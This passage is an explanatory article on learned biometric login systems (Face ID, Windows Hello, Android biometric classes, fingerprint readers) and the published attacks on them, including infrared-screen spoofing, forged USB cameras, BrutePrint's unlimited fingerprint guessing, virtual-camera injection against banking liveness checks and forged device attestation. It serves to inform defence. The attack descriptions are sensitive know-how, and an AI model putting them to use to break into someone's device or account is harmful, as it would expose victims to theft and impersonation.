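# Machine-learning authentication systems: why they join models to hardware, and where each layer can be attacked

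## What a learned authentication system consists of and why it needs hardware

A machine-learning authentication system uses a trained model to score a measured signal and so decide who someone is or which device is connecting. The signal may be a picture of a face, a fingerprint, a voice recording or the small irregularities of a radio transmitter. At enrolment, the rightful user gives a few samples and the system stores a record of them. At every later login, it compares a fresh sample with that record. On a phone, the comparison is usually one to one, because whoever picks up the phone is claiming to be its owner. Specialists call this verification, as opposed to identification, in which a system searches a whole database for a match.

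The model produces only a number. To grant access based on that number, the system also needs a sensor, a processor that can run the model, a place where other software cannot interfere with the decision, and a store for the cryptographic key that the decision releases.

### One face login, from light to signature

Apple documents Face ID, the face login on its phones and tablets, in enough detail for an outsider to follow the whole process. Apple's *Biometric security* describes how, when the user raises the phone or taps the screen, the camera unit looks for a face and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device. The unit then projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them to form a depth map, and also takes a flat infrared image. It captures a series of depth maps and flat images in random order and projects a pattern specific to the device, so a recording of an earlier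 login should not match a later one. It digitally signs the data and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor on the device's main chip that the ordinary operating system cannot read.

Inside the Enclave, two kinds of learned check run on the data. The first, called presentation attack detection (PAD) or liveness detection, tests whether a live person is present. It guards against presentation attacks, in which an attacker shows the sensor a copy of someone, such as a print, a screen or a mask. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes a neural network that the company trained only for this task.

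The other check is the matcher, a trained model and a comparison rule that together score how alike two samples are. A neural network *f* turns the captured data *x* into an embedding *f(x)*, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. During training, engineers show the network many pictures of many people and adjust it until embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart. Apple trained its network on more than a billion images. The network learns a general way to embed faces, so enrolling an owner it has never seen requires no new training. The phone runs the network on the owner's face in several poses and stores the results as the template *t*.

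A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

s(f(x), t) = (f(x) · t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖t‖)

The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The system accepts the login if s(f(x), t) reaches a fixed threshold τ. Apple does not publish Face ID's formula or threshold, but it explains that the template changes with use. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new embedding for a limited number of further matches. It may also do so after a near miss if the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, which helps it recognize users whose appearance has changed, for example because they have grown a beard.

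When the system accepts a match, it allows a stored cryptographic key to be used, a step called key release. According to Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID*, a locked phone keeps the keys to the user's most protected files encrypted, and the Face ID part of the Enclave holds the key that decrypts them. A match releases this decryption key, so the files can be opened. Restarting the phone destroys the decryption key, so the user must enter the passcode first after switching the phone on.

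For logging in to an online service, an app can also have the Enclave create a key pair whose private key never leaves it. The service sends a random challenge, and the user looks at the phone. If the face matches, the Enclave signs the challenge, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The face data and match score stay on the phone, and the app receives only whether the match succeeded.

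### Two errors and one threshold

A matcher can fail in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and that person's own template that it wrongly rejects. Both depend on the threshold:

FMR(τ) = P( s(f(x), t) ≥ τ | x and t come from different people )

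FNMR(τ) = P( s(f(x), t) < τ | x and t come from the same person )

Raising τ lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Suppose that scores between strangers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the owner's own scores follow one centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.12. A threshold of 0.41 then admits about one stranger in 50,000 and rejects the owner in 0.8% of attempts. Raising it to 0.475 cuts false matches to about one in a million but raises false rejections to 3%. Only a better model or sensor, which separates the two curves further, lowers both rates at once. Real scores don't fit bell curves this neatly, particularly in the far tail where false matches happen, so makers have to measure the rates.

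Academic papers often summarize a matcher by its equal error rate, the value at which FMR and FNMR are equal. Phone makers operate far from that point. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, a testing guide for phone makers, sets a false acceptance rate (FMR here) of 1 in 50,000 and a false rejection rate (FNMR) of 10%. At those rates, a phone refuses its owner 5,000 times for every stranger it lets in, given equal numbers of attempts by each.

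### Why the model cannot do this alone

A face makes a poor secret. Adler (2007) pointed out that the technology to take pictures of faces and fingerprints is readily available, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) notes that people cannot easily change a biometric feature as they would a password. The match score is no better as a secret, since any copy of the model can compute it. An embedding cannot simply serve as a key either, because two captures of one face never give exactly the same numbers, and a cryptographic key must be correct to the last bit. The system therefore needs a randomly generated key, and a match only permits its use. If that key sat in an ordinary file behind a software check, a thief could copy the file and bypass the check. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a hardware alternative in which each chip receives a random root key during manufacture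 that the Enclave's software can use but cannot read. Data that depend on this key are useless on any other device. On a PC, this job usually falls to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its firmware equivalent that uses keys without revealing them.

A picture does not prove that anyone is present. *Biometric Hacking* (2022), by the security firm IOActive, reports tests of face login on five Android phones that relied on ordinary flat images. The testers got past all five phones for at least one of their five test subjects, though the group was far too small to yield a success rate. They found that one phone, the OnePlus 7 Pro, unlocked if the matcher reported a match and a separate score for suspected spoofing stayed below 0.95. Presentation attack detection (PAD) therefore has its own threshold, with the same trade-off between letting in fakes and refusing the owner. Infrared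 projectors and depth cameras help because they measure something that a flat photograph lacks, but they do not eliminate the problem. Android's testing guide sorts biometric sensors into three classes by the share of presentation attacks they accept: up to 7% for Class 3, the strongest, 20% for Class 2 and 30% for Class 1.

A third difficulty is that the operating system is large, and an attacker who takes over its core, the kernel, can normally read and alter everything that ordinary programs do. Even a perfectly accurate matcher running there could fail, because the attacker could change its answer from no to yes. The solution is an isolated execution environment, a part of the processor or system that the ordinary operating system can neither read nor change. The current compatibility rules for Android phones require one for Classes 2 and 3. Matching must take place inside it, and the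 main processor must not have access to unencrypted embeddings outside it. Even a compromised kernel must not be able to insert data that logs someone in. The rules make one exception for phones with a single colour camera, where software outside the environment may read the frames, for instance to show a preview during enrolment, but may not alter them.

On the OnePlus 7 Pro, much of the face authentication ran outside such a boundary. IOActive found that an ordinary Android application, outside the secure hardware, collected the images, extracted the facial features and managed the locking and unlocking logic. The application also wrote useful details of each face check to the system log during the check. Google bases privileges on these differences. Under Android's *Biometrics*, all three classes may open the lock screen, but only Class 3 may unlock stored cryptographic keys.

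The last reason is speed. A face network performs hundreds of millions of multiplications or more for each capture, and the Android rules strongly recommend unlocking within a second. A small security processor with a low clock speed is too slow for that, so the work goes to an accelerator, a circuit built for the arithmetic of neural networks. On Apple's A11 to A13 chips, the accelerator for Face ID was part of the Secure Enclave. From the A14 and M1 onwards, Face ID has instead used a protected mode of the same neural engine that ordinary apps use, and a hardware controller wipes the engine's state each time it switches between secure and ordinary work. The newer design avoids a second accelerator, but the isolation now also depends on the controller wiping that state at every switch.

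### What a false match rate is worth to someone guessing

An FMR of *p* corresponds to a secret of −log₂ *p* bits, if the attacker has nothing better to do than try random strangers. For 1 in 50,000 that comes to 15.6 bits, a little more than a random four-digit PIN (13.3 bits) and well short of a random six-digit one (19.9 bits). After *n* independent tries the impostor's chance of at least one success is

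1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np, while np is small.

Five tries at 1 in 50,000 therefore give about 1 chance in 10,000. For a thief with one stolen phone those are poor odds.

The same formula covers several enrolled fingers or faces, since each adds another chance of a match. The figures in Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* fit this formula. The probability that a random person can unlock a phone with Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint login, is below 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and up to 1 in 10,000 with five. For Face ID, the probability is below 1 in 1 million, and up to 1 in 500,000 with a second enrolled appearance. Apple allows five failed attempts before requiring the passcode.

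Android's rules set the same ceiling of 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, for every class, though individual phones may do better. The number of tries allowed differs by class. After three failures, Classes 1 and 2 must fall back to the PIN, the password or a Class 3 sensor, while Class 3 may allow up to twenty tries.

| System | Highest published FMR | Equivalent bits | Failed tries allowed | Random impostor's chance before lockout |
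|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID, one appearance | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Face ID, two appearances | 1 in 500,000 | 18.9 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touch ID, one finger | 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Touch ID, five fingers | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Android Class 1 or 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 | 3 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| Android Class 3 | 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 | 20 | 1 in 2,500 |

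Oddly, the Android class with the most privileges also permits the most guesses. Google evidently gives more weight to resisting fakes and to isolation than to rejecting random strangers, which seems the right priority for a stolen phone.

This protection fails once the attacker can guess without limit. Suppose a thief has copied both the template and the model to another computer and has a large collection of faces, real or synthetic. At a false-match rate of 1 in 50,000, the thief has an even chance of a false match after about 35,000 comparisons. At 1 in a million, it takes about 693,000. A computer that makes a thousand comparisons a second, a modest assumption, needs 35 seconds for the first and less than twelve minutes for the second, so making the matcher twenty times better delays the thief by only about eleven minutes. The same kind of search would not find a 128-bit key in any practical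 amount of time.

Security therefore depends mainly on the limit on attempts, which holds only if the attacker cannot reset the counter or take the template elsewhere. On Apple devices, when any condition arises that requires the passcode, such as five failed face matches, the Secure Enclave discards the key that a match would have released, so even the right face can no longer unlock the device. For passcodes, Apple adds a separate storage chip with a counter. The chip raises the count before it checks a guess, so cutting the power partway through does not restore the attempt. On an iPhone, the chip also erases the protected data when the user exceeds ten attempts. Android's rules strongly recommend, but do not require, a 30-second pause after five failures and running the attempt-limiting logic inside the isolated environment.

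The bits also overstate the matcher's security in another way, because an FMR is an average over strangers. Apple warns that false matches are more likely between twins and similar-looking siblings, and for children under 13. In a 2025 presentation, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that an algorithm from the vendor IDEMIA wrongly matched pictures of two sisters, with a score that strangers reach fewer than 5 times in 10 million. The test was of a commercial recognition algorithm, not a phone, but phones must also tell similar faces apart. An FMR also doesn't measure how often an attacker with a good mask of the owner would succeed, and Android's testing guide accordingly warns that the false acceptance rate is not enough for a maker to assess targeted attacks.

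Rates this low are also hard for outside testers to check. To show with 95% confidence that an FMR is below 1 in a million, a tester needs about three million independent comparisons with no false matches. Comparing every possible pair among about 2,450 volunteers would produce that many comparisons, but they would not be independent because each volunteer appears in many pairs.

### Where an attacker can stand

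Long before phones ran neural networks, Ratha, Connell and Bolle mapped eight points where such a chain can be attacked, and later work still uses their map. Their paper, *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001), used a fingerprint system as its example, with unattended uses such as e-commerce in mind. *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) lists the points in the order the data flows: (1) the scanner, (2) the channel from the scanner to the feature extractor, (3) the feature extractor, which corresponds to today's embedding network, (4) the channel from the feature extractor to the matcher, (5) the matcher, (6) the template database, (7) the channel from the database to the matcher, and (8) the channel from the matcher to the application that requested the check.

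*Security in biometric systems* (Serratosa, 2020) covers the same points and adds two observations that still hold. Channels are hard to attack when the parts they connect share one physical device, which is a reason to integrate them on a single chip. Point 8 is especially dangerous because an attacker who can rewrite the final answer doesn't need to defeat any earlier step. Key release in effect addresses that danger, because a forged acceptance carries no signature.

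*Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022) divides the eight points into direct attacks, at the sensor, and indirect attacks, at the other seven. It argues that indirect attacks require some knowledge of how the system works and, in most cases, physical access to its components. That was a fair assumption for a scanner wired to a cabinet, but malicious software on a networked laptop can reach many of the same points remotely. The attacker's position therefore matters more than whether the attack is direct or indirect. Seven positions cover the published attacks on the modern chain.

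| Position | What the attacker can do | Points on the 2001 diagram |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the sensor | Show it a face, a print, a screen or a mask | 1 |
| On the connection | Read or replace data on the way between parts, for example on a camera's cable | 2, 4, 7, 8 |
| Ordinary program | Run with a normal user's rights, call public interfaces, read any files and logs left open | Whatever the design leaves exposed |
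| Administrator | Control the operating system, its drivers and its files, by right or after a break-in | 2 to 8, unless isolated hardware protects them |
| Another program on the same machine | Share the processor or memory chips with the login, without permission to touch its data | None |
| Holder of the device | Open it, probe it, cut its power, with time to spare | 1, and any wire or chip within reach |
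| Supplier | Shape the model, the training data, a software library or a component before delivery | 3 and 5, from the inside |

An injection attack bypasses the sensor by feeding false data into the system behind it. Anyone with access to the connection can do this, and often an administrator can too.

The row without a number covers attacks missing from the early diagram. Ratha and colleagues drew how data moves from part to part, and a program that only shares a chip with the login never touches that flow. Such a program may instead disturb the memory that holds the model, or learn something from a side channel. A side channel is information that leaks from how a computation runs, such as its time, power use or radio emissions. Serratosa treats side channels in a separate section, outside the eight points. Later maps expanded in other directions. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint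 Biometric System* (2018) describes a framework by Bartlow and Cukic with more than twenty points, which adds disloyal administrators, the operating system and the database software. The paper also notes that the framework gives no method for designing the defences.

A longer list of attack points does not by itself show that a system is weak. In slides on measuring the strength of authentication methods, NIST drew eleven attack points but found only two issues specific to biometrics, presentation attacks and the matcher's error rate. NIST said in related slides that standard controls are enough for many of the others: encryption, mutual authentication between the parts, and a limit on failed attempts.

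A counterargument is that every layer adds weaknesses of its own. A depth camera defeats photographs, but someone may be able to tap the cable that connects it. A PAD network is a second model to fool. The accelerator adds shared hardware, and the isolated environment adds firmware with bugs that outsiders cannot easily see. The claim is plausible, but it needs evidence for each layer, and the available evidence varies in strength. Some researchers have broken commercial authentication products. Others have shown an effect on a general image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories such as cats and lorries, but have not established whether the effect would survive a matcher's threshold, a liveness check and a limit of five tries.

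## False samples shown to the sensor or inserted behind it

An attacker can get a false sample to the matcher by showing it to the sensor (a presentation attack) or inserting it behind the sensor (an injection attack). Researchers have carried out both against commercial products. Every attack in this section targeted a real login or a toolkit that banking apps use, rather than a general image classifier.

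### What each sensor adds to a colour photo

A colour photo records only how much red, green and blue light a face reflects towards the lens. Infrared, depth and fingerprint sensors measure other properties, and each relies on an assumption about what attackers can copy.

A near-infrared camera records light just beyond the range of the human eye, often at a wavelength of 850 nanometres. The device's own lamps supply this light, which skin, hair and ink reflect differently from visible light. An ordinary screen emits almost none of it, so a phone screen playing a colour video of the owner looks black to the camera. This defence relies on attackers being unable to display an infrared picture of the owner, which depends on the equipment they can buy or build, not on a physical law.

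Structured light, which Face ID uses, measures shape. A projector casts a known pattern of dots, and a camera a short distance *b* to one side sees each dot shifted by

d = f b / z

where *z* is the distance to the surface and *f* the camera's focal length in pixels. Take a focal length of 600 pixels and a separation of 25 mm. A dot on a cheek 400 mm away then shifts by 37.5 pixels, and a dot on the tip of the nose, 25 mm closer, by 40. A flat print held parallel to the camera shifts all the dots equally, however good the picture on it. The assumption is that the attacker has no solid copy of the face.

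A time-of-flight camera measures depth *z* from the time *t* that light takes to reach the face and return, with z = c t / 2, where *c* is the speed of light. The same 25 mm nose depth changes the round trip by 50 mm, or about 0.17 billionths of a second. Security here also relies on the attacker having no solid copy of the face, and on the camera receiving only its own light. Light from another source with the right delay would produce a false depth.

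A photo of a fingertip shows the pattern of ridges but not their relief. Capacitive fingerprint sensors measure how strongly the skin couples electrically to a grid of electrodes. The coupling is strong where a ridge touches the surface and weak where a valley leaves an air gap. Ultrasonic sensors use sound, which bounces back strongly from the air in a valley and partly passes into the skin of a ridge. The security of both types depends on how hard it is to make a copy with the right relief and the right electrical or acoustic properties. Optical sensors take a close-up picture of the pressed finger, so they depend less on the material and are easier to fool with an image.

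### Red Bleed and the missing infrared screen

Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, relied on the assumption that attackers would not have a screen that could display infrared images. Its camera modules typically contain an infrared lamp, an infrared camera and a colour camera, but by default at the time, face recognition used only the infrared camera. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) set out to build an infrared screen.

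A liquid crystal display has a lamp at the back and two polarizing films with a layer of liquid crystal between them. The voltage on each pixel turns the polarization of the light, and the front film passes more or less of it according to the angle θ:

I = I₀ cos² θ

An ordinary screen fitted with an infrared lamp shows an even glow with no picture, because the common cheap films don't polarize light properly beyond about 700 nanometres. The team added films that also work at 850 nanometres, and the picture appeared. The parts cost about $356.

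The attack also needs physical access to the computer and two or three seconds of infrared video of the owner's face. The researchers enrolled 22 volunteers on a Windows 11 laptop, filmed each one with a separate infrared camera and played the videos to modules from HP, Lenovo and Dell. They made 20 attempts per person on each module, and all 1,320 succeeded. Repeated attempts on the same person are weak evidence about other people, so the number of volunteers limits the conclusion. If 22 out of 22 people are vulnerable, the true share of vulnerable people could still be as low as 87%, at 95% confidence, though even that would be a complete failure for a login that is supposed to resist copies.

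| What the infrared screen showed | Module attacked | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a separate, higher-resolution infrared camera | HP, Lenovo and Dell | 100% |
| Video from the HP module's own low-resolution camera, one volunteer | Lenovo | 55% |
| Video generated from colour footage, with nine infrared and colour image pairs of the target | HP | 97.73% |
| The same, with one image pair | HP | 61.25% |

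Infrared video of a particular person is hard to get secretly, while colour video is often on social media. The team therefore trained a generative model to convert colour to infrared. It encodes the red channel of a colour image as a short list of numbers, adds an embedding from a standard face matcher to preserve the person's identity, and decodes the result as an infrared image. Training makes the encodings of colour and infrared images of the same person similar, so the decoder can produce an infrared image from the encoding of a colour one.

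The paper reports two success rates for its best generated videos, 97.93% in the introduction and 97.73% in the results. The second is correct, because only one volunteer had any failures, 10 in 20 attempts, which leaves 430 successes out of 440. The 61.25% reported for a single image pair doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 440, so that test may have involved fewer people.

The generated version still required at least one real infrared image of the target, paired with a colour one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. The best public collection of matching infrared and colour faces covered 725 people, nearly all of them from Asia, and the volunteer with the failures was a white American. They expect that a larger collection would allow an attack from colour footage alone, and nothing in the login itself would prevent this.

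Two further experiments explain why the screen worked so well. Windows Hello still recognized volunteers when the researchers covered the colour camera with foil, and when they covered the module's infrared lamps and lit the face with a different infrared source. The software evidently did not require the infrared light it detected to come from the module's own lamps. Such a requirement might have helped it tell a face from a glowing screen.

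Windows Hello has a setting called enhanced anti-spoofing (EAS), which makes face recognition use the colour camera as well. Red Bleed failed when EAS was switched on. However, the researchers' screen did not show a good colour image, so the result does not establish whether EAS would stop a device that showed both good infrared and good colour images. EAS also makes login slower, needs decent light and prevents users from keeping a privacy shutter over the colour camera. Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) is a separate feature that isolates the matching and protects the data after it leaves the camera. It is not designed to stop a convincing fake placed in front of a genuine camera.

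Hu and colleagues reported the attack to Microsoft and the three manufacturers in September 2024, and Microsoft released a patch on 8 April 2025. According to Microsoft's release notes, face login now requires the colour camera to see a visible face. In effect, this moved the default towards EAS, and users can no longer log in with their face in the dark. The team warns that computers without an internet connection often receive such patches late, and that infrared iris and palm readers may depend on the same assumption.

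SySS's earlier *Biometricks* (2017) reports that a laser-printed infrared photo opened Windows Hello in every test of the default mode. With enhanced anti-spoofing (EAS) enabled, the photo still worked on Windows 10 version 1607 but not on versions 1703 and 1709. Users who upgraded from a vulnerable version stayed vulnerable until they set up face login again.

By the time of Red Bleed, a still infrared photo no longer worked reliably. Hu and colleagues believe that Microsoft had added a check for changes over time, which a video easily passes.

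### Prints and masks against phones

Many Android phones, including the five that IOActive bypassed, check the face with a single colour camera. *The 3 Levels Of Your Android Phone's Biometric Security* (Garland, 2026) reports that in September 2026 only one Android device offered face unlock at the highest security level, which Android requires to release keys.

Banking apps often run their own face check through the same colour camera. Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo attacked several of these checks, with permission, and presented the results at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2026. Strike's *DEFCON 34*, a first-hand account of the talk, describes three kinds of physical copy that still worked. The first was a high-quality print that avoided moiré, the interference pattern that often gives away a photographed screen or print. The second was a silicone mask that scattered light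 much as skin does. In the third, a live person blinked and moved their lips behind a photo with holes cut for the eyes and mouth.

The account attributes these successes largely to the threshold of the PAD model. Vendors often lower it so that customers in bad light don't get rejected, which also makes it easier for copies to pass. The account shows that such copies can work on deployed products, but it gives no number of attempts for any of the three, so readers can't tell how often copies work or compare the rate with Android's limits on accepted copies.

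### Why a perfect liveness check fails against injection

Suppose a perfect PAD model *g* never classifies a print, a screen or a mask as a live person. Let *x* be the camera data from the owner's genuine login this morning, for which the model correctly returns g(x) = live. If an attacker feeds a copy of *x* in behind the camera tonight, the model receives exactly the same numbers and must return the same answer. More training cannot help, because a secure login depends on where *x* came from and when, and *x* does not contain that information.

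The sensor has to supply it separately. In a typical design, the computer sends the sensor a fresh random number *n*, called a nonce. The sensor returns its data together with

m = MAC(k, n, x)

where *k* is a secret key that the two share and MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The computer calculates the same code and rejects the data if the results differ. An old recording fails because its code belongs to an old nonce, and a forged image fails because the forger doesn't have *k*.

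This does not protect against Red Bleed, because a genuine camera pointed at an infrared screen would produce a valid code for the false face. A system therefore needs both protections. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026) describes how Jake Moore of the security company ESET set out to show this with live deepfakes at the conference.

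### The forged infrared camera

USB, the standard connection for external cameras, does not include such a check. When someone plugs in a device, it identifies itself to the computer, which accepts the identification without verifying it. Tsarfati (2021), in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*, describes how the security firm CyberArk programmed a development board to identify itself as a camera suitable for Windows Hello. The board sent infrared images of the target and colour images of the cartoon character SpongeBob, and Windows logged the researchers in.

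The board had to send only one infrared image of the target and one entirely black image, but the infrared image alone did not work. Tsarfati suspected a liveness check that looks for changes between successive frames. Later measurements in *Red Bleed* fit that suspicion. On the modules tested there, the infrared lamp blinks at half the frame rate, so a real camera may well alternate between bright and dark frames, and a black image would look like a frame taken with the lamp off. The failure of the still photo on the infrared screen also fits, because a still photo, unlike a moving video, does not change from frame to frame.

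According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the attack works only if the owner uses face login and the attacker has physical possession of the device, infrared images of the owner and a custom USB camera. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, and expected it to interest only someone with a particular target, such as a journalist or an employee with access to valuable secrets.

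Microsoft's July 2021 update restricted face login to trusted cameras. For new users, Windows trusts whichever camera they enrol with, and existing users had to enter their PIN once after the update. An optional setting blocks external cameras from face login. ESS also prevents the attack, but only if the computer has suitable hardware and the feature is turned on. In Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved*, Tsarfati says the update reduced the opportunity for the attack but did not eliminate it.

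The SpongeBob images had also shown that the colour camera played no part in the default decision. The 2021 update addressed the connection but did not change that default. In the *Red Bleed* tests, about three years after the first discovery, the colour camera still made no difference, and this time the attackers didn't need to interfere with the connection.

### Fingerprint readers and the wire behind them

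Attackers can also insert false images into the short connection between a phone's fingerprint sensor and its main processor. In *BrutePrint* (2023), Yu Chen and Yiling He opened ten phones from five makers and placed a small circuit board on that connection. The board replaced the sensor's images with prints from a collection, which a neural network had first restyled to resemble that particular sensor's output. The attackers tried one stranger's print after another, so they did not need a copy of the owner's finger.

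The attackers used two software flaws to get around the phones' limit on failed attempts. One let them abort an attempt before the phone counted it as a failure. The other let them find out whether a print had matched even while the phone was in lockout. On the Android phones and those running Huawei's HarmonyOS, this allowed unlimited guesses. Chen and He estimated that breaking in would take roughly 3 to 14 hours with one finger enrolled, and as little as 40 minutes with several.

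Those times roughly fit the published error rates. At a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, an attacker needs about 35,000 guesses for an even chance of success, which takes almost ten hours at one guess a second. With five enrolled fingers, it takes about two hours. The iPhones in the test allowed ten extra attempts but were not unlocked, because Touch ID encrypts the data on the wire and the board could not insert its own prints.

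Some laptop sensors store the templates and run the matcher on their own chip, so the computer receives only the result. An attacker can no longer swap an image on its way to the computer, but can try to forge the result. Microsoft designed the Secure Device Connection Protocol to prevent this. The maker gives each sensor a certified key. When the sensor starts, it proves its identity and the state of its firmware to the computer, and the two agree on a session key. Each reported match then carries a code that covers a fresh nonce from the computer and the identity of the matched user.

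At Microsoft's request, the security firm Blackwing Intelligence tested the fingerprint sensors of three popular laptops, and it described the results in *A Touch of Pwn* (2023). Its researchers logged in on all three without the owner's finger. They needed physical access and an owner who had set up fingerprint login, and each laptop had a different weakness:

- The sensor in the Dell Inspiron 15 used Microsoft's protocol under Windows, but it kept a second set of templates for Linux without that protection. An unauthenticated setting determined which set the sensor consulted, so the researchers could enrol their own finger in one and have Windows accept it.
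- The Lenovo ThinkPad T14 had the protocol switched off. The sensor maker had substituted its own encryption and derived the key material from the laptop's product name and serial number, which are not secret.
- The fingerprint keyboard for Microsoft's own Surface Pro did not use the protocol at all. It communicated without encryption or authentication, so another USB device could take its place and report a successful login.

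None of these attacks broke the protocol. Two of the products did not use it, and on the third it covered only some of the sensor's functions. Protecting the connection also does not prevent other leaks, such as through a sensor's electromagnetic emissions, from which researchers have recovered fingerprints.

### Virtual cameras on the attacker's own phone

The attacks so far involve someone else's device. Face ID protects a phone's owner against a thief, but when a bank asks a new customer for a selfie video to open an account, the attacker may be the phone's owner. That attacker can modify the phone at leisure, practise on it and buy another after a failure.

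*The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023) distinguishes a phone's built-in face login from face checks inside an app. App makers usually buy these checks as a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. Banks use them to open accounts, games to verify a player's age, and dating services to confirm a profile. The SDK typically prompts the user to blink or turn, checks whether the person is live, and compares the face with a photo or identity document. It reads the images from the phone's ordinary camera software. An attacker can use a program called a virtual camera to replace those images with a file or stream of their choice.

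In 2019, *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* called liveness detection the "Achilles' heel" of biometric login and presented ways to bypass it. By 2023, Wang and colleagues, who studied 18 Android SDKs, had found sets of identity documents with good portraits selling for $5 on the black market, and tutorials with software for making animated fake videos selling for $300.

Attackers no longer need to prepare the whole video in advance. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes an attack that combines a virtual camera on Android with software that swaps faces in real time. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, accepted a case study of the attack from iProov, a company that sells face verification. IOActive (2026) also showed that virtual devices can bypass liveness detection.

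In August 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews uncovered a ready-made Android kit that makes stored photos and videos appear as a live camera feed (Okunytė, 2026, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*). The kit works on rooted phones, whose owners have removed the operating system's restrictions, and can also falsify the phone's location and hardware details. The researchers found no evidence of widespread use, according to *Researchers detail an Android toolkit that feeds fake video* (ID Tech Wire, 2026).

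Borgogno and Bernardo's project, *The Glass Perimeter*, is the broadest recent test of such checks. They released the full results in November 2026. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) reports that they found at least one bypass for each of the five biometric SDKs and eight banking and fintech apps. Strike's account of the August talk lists seven apps, eight liveness frameworks and four SDK families, and also reports a bypass for every framework. The work continued between August and November, which may explain the extra app, and the other differences probably reflect different ways of counting the same software.

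The two researchers made fake videos of Borgogno from two public photos. The videos passed a face check with a match score of 0.94 and a liveness score of 0.96. Some of the SDKs included a detector for AI-generated faces, but it was switched off in the deployments they tested.

To get such a video into an app, the researchers mapped six points in Android's camera system where an attacker can replace the images. The right point varied by SDK because each reads the camera data at a different stage. The hardest target had a protection engine that shut down the researchers' tools every nine seconds. After more than seventy versions of their script, they stopped working inside the app and replaced the images in the system's camera service, which runs as a separate process. Android isolates processes for security, so the engine could inspect only its own. The researchers fed in more than 2,600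 false frames over 90 seconds, and the engine detected nothing.

The result covers only a sample of the many vendors' products, and "at least one bypass" does not mean that every method worked on every app or on every attempt. The published accounts name no vendors, so customers cannot tell whether theirs is affected. But the weakness shown in the last experiment does not depend on a particular vendor's mistakes, because an ordinary app cannot inspect the operating system that supplies its images.

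### What each defence has to trust

Authenticating the sensor is the most direct remedy, but it requires trusting the factory that installs the keys, the firmware that protects them, and the laptop maker, who must turn authentication on and apply it to every function of the sensor. A company that builds the sensor, the processor and the operating system, as Apple does for Face ID, can enforce this. A bank's app usually cannot, because frames from an ordinary phone camera carry no proof of origin that the bank can check.

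Banks often ask for evidence about the phone instead. In device attestation, the phone's secure hardware uses a key to sign a nonce from the bank and a statement that includes whether the phone started an approved version of the operating system. The bank's server checks the signature against certificates from Google or the phone's maker. A rooted phone should fail this test. The bank has to trust that no attestation key has leaked from any phone, because a thief could use one leaked key to sign statements for other phones. It also has to trust that the operating system stays intact after startup, because the statement may not show a later break-in.

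Criminals already attack this step. Talsec's *[Alert] Hirudo* (2026) describes an Android trojan, first documented by the security firm ThreatFabric in October 2026, that replaces a victim's banking app with an altered copy. The copy passes requests for Google's integrity check to the criminals' server, which returns a forged result. The copy also re-signs hardware attestations with a leaked key. Talsec concludes that the existing checks are not enough, but it sells a competing form of protection and so has an interest in that conclusion. The certificates for the leaked key were already on Google's revocation list, so a bank whose server checked it could have rejected them.

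Injection detection checks for signs that no real camera was involved, such as the name of a known virtual camera, unnatural timing between frames or traces of image generation. Checks inside the app share the weakness that Borgogno and Bernardo exploited. ID Tech Wire reports that the Cybernews researchers recommend issuing unpredictable liveness challenges from the server and verifying a nonce in hardware.

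How much a challenge helps depends on how the attacker makes the video. Suppose the server has the phone's screen flash six times, each time in one of four colours, and looks for the reflections on the user's face. A prerecorded video has a 1 in 4,096 (4⁶) chance of showing the right sequence. A real-time face swap starts from live footage of the attacker, who can sit in front of the flashing screen and turn or blink on request. The defender must then rely on the face-swap software leaving visible errors, which becomes less likely as the software improves.

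For existing customers, a bank can avoid the problem by relying on a key in the phone's secure hardware, which the phone's built-in biometric login unlocks. New customers don't have such a key yet, so to enrol them without trusting a picture from their own phone, the bank needs other evidence, such as a branch visit or the signed data on a passport's chip. The chip data proves that the passport is genuine, but not who is holding it.

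## What the learned matcher can be made to accept

A mask or a deepfake passes a matcher because it resembles the owner. But the matcher only tests whether a score reaches a threshold, so other inputs can pass while resembling somebody else or nobody. Most of the evidence for this comes from open-source face and voice matchers, and the rest comes from tests on two commercial services, the face login BioID and Microsoft's Azure speaker verification.

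### The acceptance region

For a template *t* and a threshold τ, the matcher accepts every input in the set

A(t) = { x : s(f(x), t) ≥ τ }

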